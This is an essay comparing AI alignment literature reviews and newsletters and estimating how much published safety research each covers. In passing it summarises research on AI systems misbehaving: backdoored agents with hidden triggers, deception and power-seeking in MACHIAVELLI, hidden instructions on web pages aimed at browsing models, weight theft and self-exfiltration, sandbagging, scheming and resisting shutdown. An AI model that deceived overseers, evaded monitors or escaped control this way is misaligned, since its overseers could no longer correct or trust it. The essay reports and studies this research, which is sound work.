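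Larks's admissions support Flint. Someone who doesn't check the proofs and sometimes can't follow the argument can report what a paper is about, but can't be sure how much it matters. There is some evidence that Larks could recognise important work. In 2016 he picked out MIRI's "Logical Induction", which shows how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The following year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely, Larks reported, because the paper had impressed one of its reviewers. Two judges therefore agreed about the paper soon after it appeared, but their agreement doesn't show that it changed the field.

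Hindsight is also difficult to use. In 2021 Larks looked up the 2018 and 2019 winners of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships. He estimated from the abstracts on their websites that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in the previous three years, and that only two had worked on a paper he considered highly relevant. The check was useful, although Open Philanthropy apparently hadn't intended the fellowships specifically for safety. But it measured only whether the papers were on the right subject, while Flint was asking how good they were.

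Flint also rejected Larks's account of how the field would succeed. Larks described a flywheel in which researchers attract people to the field by identifying interesting problems, then solve them, which brings prestige and attracts more people. Flint replied that growth usually makes deep work harder, just as a company or a body of code becomes harder to work in as it gets bigger, because most people find it difficult to ignore the mess around them. He wanted the field to aim for depth and accept growth as a necessary side effect.

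A commenter named Linda thought he was overestimating the harm from noise. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, so more weak papers would barely affect him. She thought academics did too little deep work mainly because of pressure to keep publishing. She also argued that many people already wanted to help for the right reasons, and that discouraging them would do more damage than supporting them.

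Flint agreed about those people and said he would help any of them, whatever their experience. He worried about drawing others in through prestige. Linda wasn't sure whether prestige did more good or harm, but expected the field to need it for other reasons. The disagreement matters for the comparison because, under the flywheel, a paper earns credit for the people it attracts as well as for its results. If Flint is right, attracting some of them should count against the paper.

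## How did the ML Safety Newsletter address machine learning researchers?

Hendrycks introduced the ML Safety Newsletter as part of "a larger community building effort". He was trying to reach machine learning researchers, the people Larks's flywheel was supposed to attract, few of whom were likely to read the forums. They had their own conferences, benchmarks and standards for experiments. Hendrycks wanted to show them that safety research could meet those standards, so he covered mainly empirical papers from the conferences where they submitted their own work. The first issue covered papers from ICLR, and the third, *NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, covered papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference.

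### Dividing safety into four problems

The newsletter's four headings (robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety) came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap that Hendrycks had just published with three co-authors. The paper described all four problems as ready for research. It used "monitoring" to mean identifying hazards and "external safety" to mean reducing the hazards of deployment. Another version of the paper called the fourth problem "systemic safety", a name the newsletter was using by its seventh issue. Hendrycks also summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, where he said its purpose was to make the case for safety to the broader machine learning community.

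Alignment is only one of the four problems in this scheme, whereas forum writers often used the word for the whole subject. The wider scheme suited Hendrycks's readers because someone who studied why image classifiers fail on unusual photographs could find work on that question under robustness without first accepting any argument about powerful AI. Of the 28 entries in the third issue, 21 come under robustness or monitoring. The idea that AI systems may tend to seek power, which forum writers had discussed at length, gets one line under alignment.

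Hendrycks usually introduced such worries through an experiment. In the first issue he covered TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) did 17 per cent worse on it than one with 125 million. Hendrycks concluded that simply training more capable models might make the problem worse, which was a useful example for readers who expected safety problems to disappear as models improved.

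In the third issue he described "secret turns", in which an agent behaves normally until a trigger appears and then carries out a hidden procedure. Researchers had produced this behaviour by altering a small fraction of what an agent observed in training. The phrase seems to echo "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system cooperating until it is strong enough to stop. The experiment shows only that an attacker can plant such behaviour, and doesn't test whether a system would develop it unprompted.

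The seventh issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, *An Example of an Emergent Internal Optimizer*, also has a title that overstates its contents. The Center's writers covered a paper comparing two ways of teaching a language model a task, by putting examples in its prompt and by training it further. Both changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. The writers took this as evidence for "inner optimizers", a forum idea about models that learn to run their own search for solutions. They added that the paper didn't show the whole model to be a coherent optimizer, and that the researchers had tested only fairly small models.

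The early issues also contain the kind of criticism that a conference reviewer might make. In the third issue, Hendrycks pointed out that researchers had used only easy cases to test a method for spotting unfamiliar images, and he named a harder test they could have run. In the eighth, the writers discussed a language model that drafted political statements for a group to agree on. People rated its statements above human ones, but the writers noted that the researchers hadn't discussed whether the statements were just more watered down. Shah avoided strong criticism partly because he expected authors to change his mind. The ML Safety Newsletter's objections were narrower than the kind he avoided, and readers could check them against the papers.

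### An issue from 2023

Issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter, from about April 2023, describes seven papers at some length and mentions three more in a sentence each.

The first of the seven introduces the tuned lens, a tool for seeing how a language model's prediction of the next word changes as text passes through its layers. The summary describes the method only as one that "fits an affine transformation to the outputs of intermediate Transformer hidden layers". Few people besides machine learning researchers would understand this without further explanation.

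Two papers concern alignment. One presents MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that uses millions of annotations to measure deception, power-seeking and other bad behaviour by AI agents in simulated worlds. Agents trained to pursue a goal sometimes behaved ruthlessly, and ethical prompts or an "artificial conscience" partly reduced this. The other paper describes an alternative to training a model on flawed text and then trying to correct it. The researchers built human preferences into the initial training, and their best method cut undesirable output by a factor of ten without hurting performance.

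A short entry on robustness covers a way to make text classifiers harder to fool. Two longer entries cover systemic safety. The first describes a proposal for AI chips to keep periodic logs of their memory, so that a developer can prove to an inspector that a large training run followed the rules without handing over its data. According to the issue, nobody had yet written such rules. The second lists attacks that become possible once a language model can browse the web or run code, such as hiding instructions on a public page for the model to find.

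The seventh and last paper is the most openly about catastrophe. It argues that competition will favour selfish, efficient AI systems because these will spread fastest, and that humanity could eventually lose control of its future. The Center's writers set out the argument step by step and contrast it with the more common worry about a single system seizing power. Their entry requires far less knowledge of AI risk than the tuned lens entry requires of neural networks. They had criticised experiments freely, but they raise no objection to this argument. Hendrycks wrote the paper himself, yet the summary calls it only "this conceptual paper". In a similar case, Shah had identified himself as an author and withheld his opinion.

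Readers who wanted more could take the Center's online course, which covered the same four problems. Possible disasters, such as AI weapons and systems that seek power, came only at the end.

### An issue from 2026

Alice Blair, who tells LessWrong readers "I write the ML Safety Newsletter", posted issue 19 on 12 March 2026. The issue covers four papers, starting with *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. Each entry begins with a one-sentence summary and ends with a part called "Why This Matters".

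In the first paper, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to admit breaking its safety policy. In a quarter of training cases, the model did a task and then reported on its own compliance. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned a reward for accuracy whether or not it had misbehaved. The researchers kept this reward separate from the reward for doing tasks well, to avoid giving the model a reason to lie. The trained model confessed much more often in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Blair warned that confessions could lose their value if developers used them to train the bad behaviour away, since this would favour dishonest systems as well as harmless ones.

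In the second paper, researchers had AI agents and ten professional security testers look for weaknesses in a large university's computer network. The best agent outscored nine of the ten testers and cost $59 an hour. Blair explained that earlier tests had mostly used artificial networks or compared AI with non-experts.

The third paper concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who can send only a little data out of a guarded data centre could compress the model so severely that it worked badly, then repair the stolen copy with more training. Researchers from the Center and two universities found that this repair can require relatively little training. Training one small model from scratch took 7 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but restoring a compressed one to similar performance took 1 billion. Unlike the 2023 issue, this one names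 the Center as a source of the research.

Blair also treats the AI system itself as a possible thief, but uses the term "self-exfiltration" without defining it or explaining why a model might try to escape. A sceptical machine learning researcher would have little basis for judging this threat. The Center assumed technical knowledge in its tuned lens entry, whereas Blair assumes that readers already take a rebellious AI seriously. Blair still expects them to know what fine-tuning is, but explains the experiments in much plainer language than the Center did.

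The fourth entry has the weakest evidence. It covers a study of conversations in which people gave up some of their own judgement to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to the opening summary, a growing number of Claude users are becoming disempowered. But the trend comes from conversations on which users had left feedback, and these may not be typical, so they can't establish how many users are affected. Blair also notes further down that actual disempowerment is hard to measure from chats alone.

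A few months earlier, issue 15 of the ML Safety Newsletter had covered a warning about this kind of overstatement. It came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had critiqued research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The institute complained of anecdotes from unrealistic settings, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations, including by secondary sources. The newsletter's writers thought some of the criticism was unfair to a field that has to move quickly, but they agreed that careless work could look like advocacy and be taken less seriously. This risk mattered because the newsletter had set out to win over sceptical scientists.

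By then the writers had also dropped some of the original format. In at least issues 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, they said the newsletter should be "palatable" to machine learning researchers. They used "accessible" in issue 9 and included no such statement in issue 10. Issue 10 still used the four headings, but issue 16 (*Prophet Arena*) and issue 19 did not. The lists of one-line links are gone too. For a reader looking up old work, the newer entries are easier to understand, but there are fewer of them and no subject headings to follow from one issue to the next.

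### How often did it come out?

Hendrycks had dropped the word "monthly" by the second issue. The dates of the early issues are approximate. The first covers ICLR submissions, which researchers make in the autumn, and issue 9 announced that the AI Safety Newsletter, launched on 10 April 2023, had "just launched". The Center for AI Safety posted issue 10 on 13 September of that year. The Reletter directory gives rounded ages, which put issue 14 around the middle of 2025 and the next two by early autumn. It listed only the first eighteen issues, but Blair's profile gives exact dates for issues 17, 18 and 19.

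| Issues | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| #1 to #9 | Autumn 2021 to about April 2023 | A little over two months |
| #9 to #10 | About April to 13 September 2023 | About five months |
| #10 to #14 | 13 September 2023 to about mid-2025 | About five months |
| #14 to #19 | About mid-2025 to 12 March 2026 | Under two months |

The newsletter slowed sharply after issue 9 and then recovered. The last two gaps between issues were 62 and 51 days. Reletter lists Hendrycks and Blair as the newsletter's authors, and the faster issues include the three on Blair's profile, so having a regular writer may have helped. On 8 June 2026, almost three months after issue 19, the profile did not show issue 20.

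The Center has published its non-technical AI Safety Newsletter ("No technical background required") much more steadily than its technical one. The 86 issues between April 2023 and 24 November 2026 came out about sixteen days apart on average. The newsletter began as a weekly and slowed down in 2024, but the Center still published seventeen issues that year, compared with at most three issues of the technical newsletter. Despite the similar name, Apart Research's weekly ML Safety Updates are unrelated to either newsletter.

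Its schedule has become more regular since. Issues 68 and 69 came out 39 days apart in early 2026, but from 21 July to 24 November a new issue appeared every second Tuesday. Laura Hiscott is listed first on issues 75 to 86, usually alongside Hendrycks and the Center. Blair is also credited on two of them, and several earlier issues are on Blair's profile. One came out the day after issue 19 of the technical newsletter, and two more followed within a month.

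The two schedules suggest that the Center has found steady staff time more easily for news about governments and companies than for technical research. This is an inference from dates and bylines, since neither record includes staffing figures. The subject matter could explain some of the difference. An election or a lawsuit has to go into the next issue, whereas a paper on stealing model weights can wait a month, and fewer people can explain it well. Early readers of the technical newsletter could also follow new papers on the ML Safety Reddit and Twitter feeds, so a late issue mattered less to those who mainly wanted to keep up.

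## How do the shallow reviews map the field each year?

While Shah and the ML Safety Newsletter's writers summarised papers and Larks judged organisations, Leech and co-authors reviewed research agendas, filling in the same short form for each. In the first edition, they argued that nobody can improve how a field divides its people and money without knowing how it divides them now. They thought most existing maps were too old to show this, and that researchers had little shared knowledge of which ideas others had abandoned or renamed, or why.

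Leech had seen how quickly a map of the field can go out of date. When he entered the field, people warned him that it had no settled paradigm, and five years later he found that the active research agendas had completely changed. He wondered whether they would all change again by 2028, but suspected that a couple would survive this time.

### Three editions

Leech (technicalities on the forums) and a co-author called Stag wrote the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023). Leech listed an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties. He had wanted to cover only alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evals (tests of what a model can do or tends to do).

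He left out governance and advocacy because they get attention anyway. He also left out secret work and didn't look for the considerable research by ordinary labs and academics who don't call it alignment. He warned that nobody, including the authors, had read all the material, and that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

One commenter thought these choices reinforced the forums' insularity, and pointed to 16 academic projects on safe machine learning that the US National Science Foundation had funded. An author replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing anything relevant to AGI (AI with the full range of human abilities). The next edition included the foundation's programme anyway and named Li in the entry.

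Five people wrote the 2024 edition, including Stephen McAleese, who also worked on the 2025 edition, and technicalities. They started from the previous year's list and set aside agendas that had published nothing since. They searched conferences and arXiv for work that never reached the forums, collected every Alignment Forum post, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They described their inclusion criterion as "vibes". One commenter had told them not to do the review, arguing that its length fooled people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed, but warned readers that activity isn't the same as progress.

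The 2025 edition's list of exclusions is a poor guide to its contents. Arb Research excludes misuse and general tests of capability, yet one entry covers tests of whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and another covers measures of progress towards human-level AI. The reviewers also tried to include half-formed research, but admitted that they mostly caught work already developed enough for a paper.

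| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | 27 November 2023 | 29 December 2024 | Mid-December 2025 |
| Time per entry | Not stated | About one hour | About two hours |
| Entries, counted from the headings | About 55 | About 65 | Just over 70, plus the AI companies |
| Links, by the reviewers' estimate | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Main headings | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Make AI solve it; Theory; Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Safety by design; Make AI solve it; Theory; Miscellaneous | Labs; Black-box safety; White-box safety; Safety by construction; Make AI solve it; Theory; Multi-agent first; Evals |

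Between 2023 and 2025, the number of links in the shallow reviews quadrupled, while the number of entries rose by only about a third. Most of the growth therefore came from longer lists of papers under each heading, which grew from about four links per entry to about eleven.

### How the 2025 team worked

The team drafted a set of agendas from the previous year's list, its own expertise and the first papers it found. It collected about 300 links by hand, then built software to gather more and sort them initially with language models. Team members then reviewed and reclassified the filtered links themselves. They also tried generating the categories automatically from the papers, but were unimpressed with the results.

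The reviewers then divided about 70 agendas among themselves. When an agenda seemed to have produced nothing that year, they usually asked the people involved whether they had missed something. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of around 80 pages. The team revised it, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

In one place, Arb Research reports over 3,000 raw links and about 800 in the finished review, and in another, over 2,000 and about 700. The papers listed under all the headings add up to 826, including 54 under the AI companies. Some papers appear under several headings, so 800 and 700 could both be roughly right, the first counting repeats and the second leaving them out.

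Two hours is very little time for some of these lists. The entry on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find weaknesses, has 57 outputs. If it got the average amount of time, the reviewers spent about two minutes on each output, and less once writing is counted. They describe part of the job as "skimming papers, staring at long lists". A commenter on the 2023 edition, who had written about three detailed assessments of other people's agendas, said that just stating clearly why they disagreed had taken something like 100 hours each time.

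The team published a website, a spreadsheet, its code and the roughly 3,300 links it had considered, so anyone can check what the reviewers found and left out. Nobody can check this way for the papers that Shah's recommendation software never showed him.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry begins with the agenda's aim in a sentence or so, then gives a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk. In 2023 the rest of the entry covered some of the people involved, an estimate of the workforce, the year's outputs, criticisms, funders and the money available.

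The reviewers estimate the workforce in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time people as one. Their 2024 estimates ran from 0.5 FTEs, for an attempt to define the boundary between an agent and its environment, to more than 1,000, for the ordinary training that companies use to make chatbots behave well. Many of the estimates are wide ranges, and some are only question marks.

The 2023 form also had a line for five questions from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, such as whether a group had trustworthy leaders and could keep secrets. The answer in every entry was a question mark. Leech wanted to remind researchers how little they often knew about one another. Having made that point, the team dropped the line in 2024.

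In its place, technicalities and colleagues added their best guesses about each agenda's type of work and the difficulty of the alignment problem it was meant to address. They adapted both classifications from Richard Ngo, an early contributor to Shah's newsletter. The types of work are engineering, studying a model's behaviour from outside, studying the algorithms inside it, and supplying mathematical or philosophical concepts for the other three.

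The reviews call the level of difficulty an agenda is aimed at its target case. An agenda aimed at the optimistic case may work if a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing and if models can't easily deceive people without practice. One aimed at the worst case should still help if models commonly seek power, hide messages in their output and coordinate with one another. The pessimistic case covers everything in between.

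By 2025 the reviewers had stopped collecting public funding figures. The earlier shallow reviews gave readers at least some of the numbers they needed to compare research with funding, as Larks had tried to do.

### Weak-to-strong generalization, field by field

The 2025 website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has a one-screen entry, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on research that uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem if they one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

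Its theory of change has three steps. Researchers first look for techniques that supervise a more capable model better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. They then check whether the techniques fail as models improve. Finally, they use the techniques to keep stronger systems aligned, and measure where the supervision fails. The 2024 entry had only the first two steps, in the same words, so it explained how researchers might learn that supervision was failing but not how this would make anyone safer.

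The reviewers classify the work as engineering, aimed at the "average case". In 2024 they called this "optimistic", which a footnote in that edition explains was their own name for what Ngo called the average case. They have since gone back to his term, so the new label doesn't mean they changed their minds about the agenda. The 2025 methods section still defines "optimistic".

The review's estimate is that 2 to 20 FTEs work on the agenda, compared with 10 to 50 the year before. The ranges overlap between 10 and 20, so the workforce could have stayed steady or fallen from 50 people to two. The estimate for ordinary chatbot training also fell, from over 1,000 to over 500 "in some sense". Companies almost certainly did not halve this work in 2025, so the change probably reflects a different way of counting.

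The entry ends with the titles and authors of four papers:

- *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*
- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*
- *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*
- *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*

The entry doesn't explain any of the papers' findings. The second paper's title suggests a problem for anyone who wants models to supervise each other, but the entry lists it like any other output of the agenda. Shah's summaries would have explained the problem. This entry is mainly useful for deciding which papers to read.

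### How the categories changed

Many entries in the 2024 review were named after a group or its founder. Arb Research describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". For example, "Timaeus: Developmental interpretability" became "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", and the entry for the company AE Studio became an entry for the company's method of looking for overlooked ideas. Newcomers can now more easily find everyone working on a problem, but returning readers will find it harder to learn what happened to a particular group.

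The reviewers also replaced names that people disputed. In 2023 they called ordinary chatbot training "prosaic alignment". A commenter objected that Paul Christiano had coined the term for aligning prosaic AI, meaning AI built with roughly today's methods, not for alignment techniques that are themselves prosaic. The 2024 edition acknowledges this in a footnote and uses "iterative alignment" instead, partly because the reviewers thought the people they covered should be able to endorse the name. By 2025 that heading covered several separate entries.

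The treatment of evals changed the most. The 2024 edition put evals and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in the same section on understanding existing models, and one entry covered nearly all tests of capability and safety. The 2025 edition has a main section for evals, with twelve entries. The section's web page, *Evals* (2025), also gives the number of papers in each entry.

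Because of these changes, a reader tracing one subject may have to look under different headings each year. Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability, has its own entry in 2025, but in 2024 one paper on it was in the general evals entry and another was under indirect ways of monitoring deception. The categories seem to have improved. In 2024 the reviewers noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "Miscellaneous", and took this as a sign that either their categories or the whole tree structure was wrong. In 2025 they kept the tree but removed that section.

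Each edition also has a "graveyard" for agendas the reviewers know to be inactive. In 2023 it mostly contained ideas, with notes on what had replaced them. One note said that people now used other names for debate, in which two AI systems argue so that a human judge can find the truth. In 2024 the graveyard mostly listed organisations and people who had left OpenAI. It also included MIRI's work on agent foundations, but agent foundations has its own entry in 2025, with ten outputs. Debate is also back under its old name, with six outputs. The graveyard is therefore more reliable for finding out that a team has closed than for judging whether work on its ideas has ended.

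Even a team's fate could be hard to record. OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build an AI system that could do alignment research. The 2024 reviewers crossed out the team's name but kept its agenda, and a reader asked whether the whole team had gone. The reader accepted an author's answer that related work seemed to be continuing elsewhere at OpenAI and that other parts of the community were still pursuing the agenda.

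### Which problems do the agendas address?

Since 2024 the reviewers have also guessed which core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They took the problems from an August 2023 post by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the website, lists the 13 problems and gives the number of agendas linked to each. The reviewers call the list "noncanonical" and say it reflects one particular view of the field.

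Three problems account for 79 of the 128 links: goals learned in training may lead a system astray in new situations (29 agendas), a superintelligent system could fool human supervisors (26), and human values are hard to specify (24). Only six agendas address the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist being switched off or changed.

Some of the small numbers result from the review's scope and don't necessarily show that a problem is neglected. No agenda is linked to the problem that a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe might be too complicated for people to understand, but in 2024 technicalities and colleagues explained that this problem was largely outside their scope. They said the same of three other problems, including the risk that somebody else will release an unsafe system first, which has three links in 2025. Much of the work on that risk is in policy, which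 the reviews exclude.

The links are also only as reliable as the reviewers' guesses. The reviewers connect weak-to-strong generalization to the danger that a superintelligent system could hack software that monitors it, but they could just as well have connected it to the danger to human supervisors, since the weaker model stands in for people.

### Checking the entries

The entry on weak-to-strong generalization names Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David D. Baek. Engels and Baek are two of the first paper's four authors. Belrose didn't write any of the four papers but was on the longer 2024 list, so the reviewers may have carried the name over. The other three papers have 17 authors, none of whom is listed, so someone using the list to decide whom to contact would miss them.

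The reviewers never promised a complete list. When a commenter asked them in 2023 to add more people from a New York University group, an author did so and explained that the names were there to help readers get their bearings, not as an honour. The names don't always help with this. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on using simple tools to study concrete safety problems, lists ten people, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They may well have written something relevant, but Amodei is unlikely to be able to give a new researcher much help with an experiment.

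Some entries share the same theory of change, word for word. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. The steering entry, *Inference-time* (2025), covers changing a model's internal activity while it is running. Their shared theory of change is a long series of assumptions, such as that deception is hard for a model without practice, and it mentions neither technique.

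The passage comes from the 2023 review's entry on chatbot training, where the reviewers labelled it as assumptions they had attributed to the companies. Leech noted that he hadn't seen any of the companies state this theory. In the 2025 review, the passage appears under narrower techniques without that label, so a reader could easily take it for what the researchers working on those techniques believe.

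Researchers listed in the reviews pointed out other mistakes. In a comment on the 2023 edition, a researcher on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical approach to alignment, said it had about two full-time workers and another major contributor. The reviewers had listed three to six. Another researcher asked why the post credited them with a grant that the funder had refused. About a week later, the funder wrote that the grant was coming after all because a donor had given more money.

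The most thorough public check of a single entry came from Dovetail, a small group that tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically. A member objected to the core problem the 2024 reviewers had chosen for the group and said the work was "definitely not worst-case". The member also corrected the reviewers' estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs to two and added a missing name, and technicalities and colleagues made the changes. People are more likely to comment when something is wrong, so most entries may be better than this one was, but its errors are a reason to be cautious about the parts of an entry that depend on guesswork.

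The authors usually accepted corrections quickly. When Steve Byrnes, who studies how social instincts in the brain might help with alignment, pointed out that he had dropped off the 2024 list, they put him back. But corrections didn't always reach every copy or carry over to the next edition. In 2023, one author fixed a misspelt surname in the LessWrong post, but the mistake remained in another copy. That year a commenter pointed out that a summary of an agenda had been listed as a critique of it, and had to post the same correction again in 2024.

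A more serious complaint about the 2025 edition came from someone at AE Studio, who reported that the three outputs in AE Studio's entry had working links but titles that didn't match any real paper or post. The entry also listed a critique that didn't exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented the titles and the critique without the reviewers noticing, but didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. When a different reader asked about AI assistance, an author replied that the team had written the review entirely themselves and had explained in the methods how they used language models.

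Criticisms of an agenda are the part of an entry most likely to disappear from one edition to the next. The 2023 edition listed two critiques of QACI, a proposal for getting an AI system to work out its own goal. A reader of the 2024 edition reported that one critique had apparently been deleted by its author, and the entry now reads "none found", omitting the other critique as well. The entry on predicting the behaviour of powerful AI with formal models also had a critique in 2023 and "none found" in 2024. The 2024 entry on weak-to-strong generalization listed a critique by the blogger nostalgebraist, but the 2025 website entry lists none. Arb Research warns that its coverage of criticism is probably "severely lacking", but someone who reads only the latest edition could still conclude that nobody has objected to an agenda when the same reviewers had listed an objection a year or two earlier.

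## How much of the published research did they cover?

The share of alignment research that each of the four series covered depends on what counts as alignment research. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) catalogues research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole world. It lists 73 technical papers from safety organisations for 2019 and 50 for 2020. Including papers from everyone else brings the totals to 92 and 82, and including blog posts as well brings them to 125 and 161. A summary that covered 40 items in each year would therefore have covered a larger share in 2020 than in 2019 if only papers count, but a smaller share if blog posts count too.

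### What the series contain

The only available count of the newsletter database comes from *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), which collected many kinds of alignment writing, including 420 of the newsletter's summaries. The full database is almost certainly larger. Shah had sent out about 170 issues by then, so 420 summaries would be fewer than three per issue, whereas issue #3 had eleven and issue #94 had eight. Shah's spreadsheet also contains bare links and a few papers he never sent to subscribers.

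Larks tagged and commented on about 110 papers, posts and other items in his 2021 edition. More than 40 are tagged as policy, strategy or forecasting, and only a little over 30 have technical tags, such as interpretability, value learning or agent foundations. The rest include ethics papers, introductions for beginners and a short story about being a machine learning algorithm.

Shah called the 2020 edition a "stark demonstration" of how much work his newsletter didn't cover. He explained that he concentrated on technical alignment, with some governance and some work on AI capabilities, while Larks covered many organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. If the 2020 edition had a similar mix to the 2021 one, much of what Shah had missed was work he wasn't trying to include.

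The ML Safety Newsletter's entries are harder to total because its issues vary so much in size. The third issue had 28 entries, the ninth had 10 and the nineteenth had 4. The 2025 shallow review is by far the largest of these collections for a single year. Arb Research's lower figure of about 700 links is better for measuring coverage because it probably leaves out repeats.

### Outside counts of the literature

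The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* aims for nearly complete coverage of formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that work at least partly on safety. It includes about 360 of these items, plus about 570 others, such as older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, for which it doesn't try to be complete. To be included, a paper had to be written for researchers and motivated by the safety of transformative AI, though it didn't have to mention the subject. Papers that would probably have been written without that motivation were left out.

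Kirchner and colleagues started with 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. They then trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on the alignment research they had collected, and it identified 4,621 more articles. So the total depended heavily on whether a person or the classifier decided what was relevant.

In 2026 a former trader named Corm used Anthropic's Claude models to build a database for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Corm started with about 350 papers from Claude and some existing lists, then collected roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers. Blog posts and other work missing from arXiv are under-represented, and which papers the citation search could find depended on the initial 350.

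The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 until the middle of 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and put 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety category. The count has separate categories for ethics and fairness, for truthfulness, and for reliability and explaining models' decisions, so its safety total excludes much of what other people call safety research.

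| Source | Years | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | 2016–2020 | Formal research by 17 safety organisations | About 360 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to 2022 | arXiv papers in the original collection | 707 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to 2022 | Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to 2022 | Further articles found by the classifier | 4,621 |
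| Corm | 2020–2026 | Mostly arXiv papers, found through citations | Close to 4,000 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | Papers at three conferences | 2,328 |

The classifier found more articles in 2022 than Corm's whole database held four years later, even though the field had grown a great deal in between. The count therefore depends at least as much on the method as on the date.

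Corm also thought that most of the papers were not substantive, because academics have to publish novel work to advance their careers whether or not it makes AI safer. If that is right, a summary could leave out most of the literature without losing much of value. But Corm had started learning about the field only about a month earlier and didn't explain how to tell which papers were substantive. The remark is only a reason not to treat low coverage as a failure in itself.

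### Some rough comparisons

The best available estimate of Larks's coverage compares the 2021 review with the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* for 2020, which has 82 technical papers, or 161 items including blog posts. If the field produced as much in 2021, the 30 or so items with technical tags in Larks's review would be about 40 per cent of the papers, or 20 per cent of the papers and blog posts combined. Both percentages are probably too high, since Larks's items include some blog posts and the database's compilers knew they were missing papers from 2020.

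His coverage also varied by organisation. He warned that he understated CHAI's output far more than anyone else's, whereas a small organisation with one report would get full coverage. Because the review compares output with budgets, this makes large groups look less productive for their money than they are. Larks partly allowed for this by noting that academic groups also publish more work of little relevance, and that he had picked what seemed to be CHAI's best.

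*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts only 31 safety papers accepted at the three conferences in all of 2021. Hendrycks's third issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, on NeurIPS alone, had 28 entries, but he used a much wider definition of safety, so he can't have covered nearly everything. By 2026, coverage would be low under any definition. ICLR and ICML together accepted 999 safety papers that year, while a newsletter with four papers every two months would cover 24.

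The 2025 shallow review kept up much better. The same count gives 744 safety papers at the three conferences in 2025, against about 700 links in the review. But many of those links go to blog posts, company reports and preprints, so the review must have left out a large number of the conference papers. It's hard to say more without matching the two lists, partly because a paper can appear on arXiv in one year and at a conference in the next.

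The review matches the conference papers more closely in some subjects than in others. Interpretability accounts for 28 per cent of the conference papers since 2019, and about a quarter of the papers listed in the review are in its section on looking inside models. But 298 conference papers, or 13 per cent, are about adversarial robustness, meaning robustness to hostile inputs. Arb Research has no entry with that name, though some of these papers may be in the long list on red-teaming.

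### What academics and forum writers miss of each other's work

A researcher named Jacob pointed out in a comment on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* that it included one paper by Hendrycks but left out another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. He worried that this bias would hurt junior PhD students in particular, since many were doing excellent work outside any safety organisation.

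One of the compilers agreed there was a bias, but thought it favoured safety organisations, especially small ones, because they tended to answer emails. The compilers found papers by asking organisations for lists and by checking the references in review articles. Following citations from paper to paper had taken too long, and neither of them had the technical expertise to do it well. They had ruled out including everything relevant to safety because there was far too much.

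Jacob then raised a harder problem with choosing papers by their motivation. His example was verification, which tries to prove that a neural network will behave as required. He expected that if MIRI researchers had worked on verification and other academics had ignored them, the database would have included their papers. In reality, two early academic papers had started an active line of research, and the database had omitted one of them. Under this rule, a paper could be left out because it had succeeded with a wider audience.

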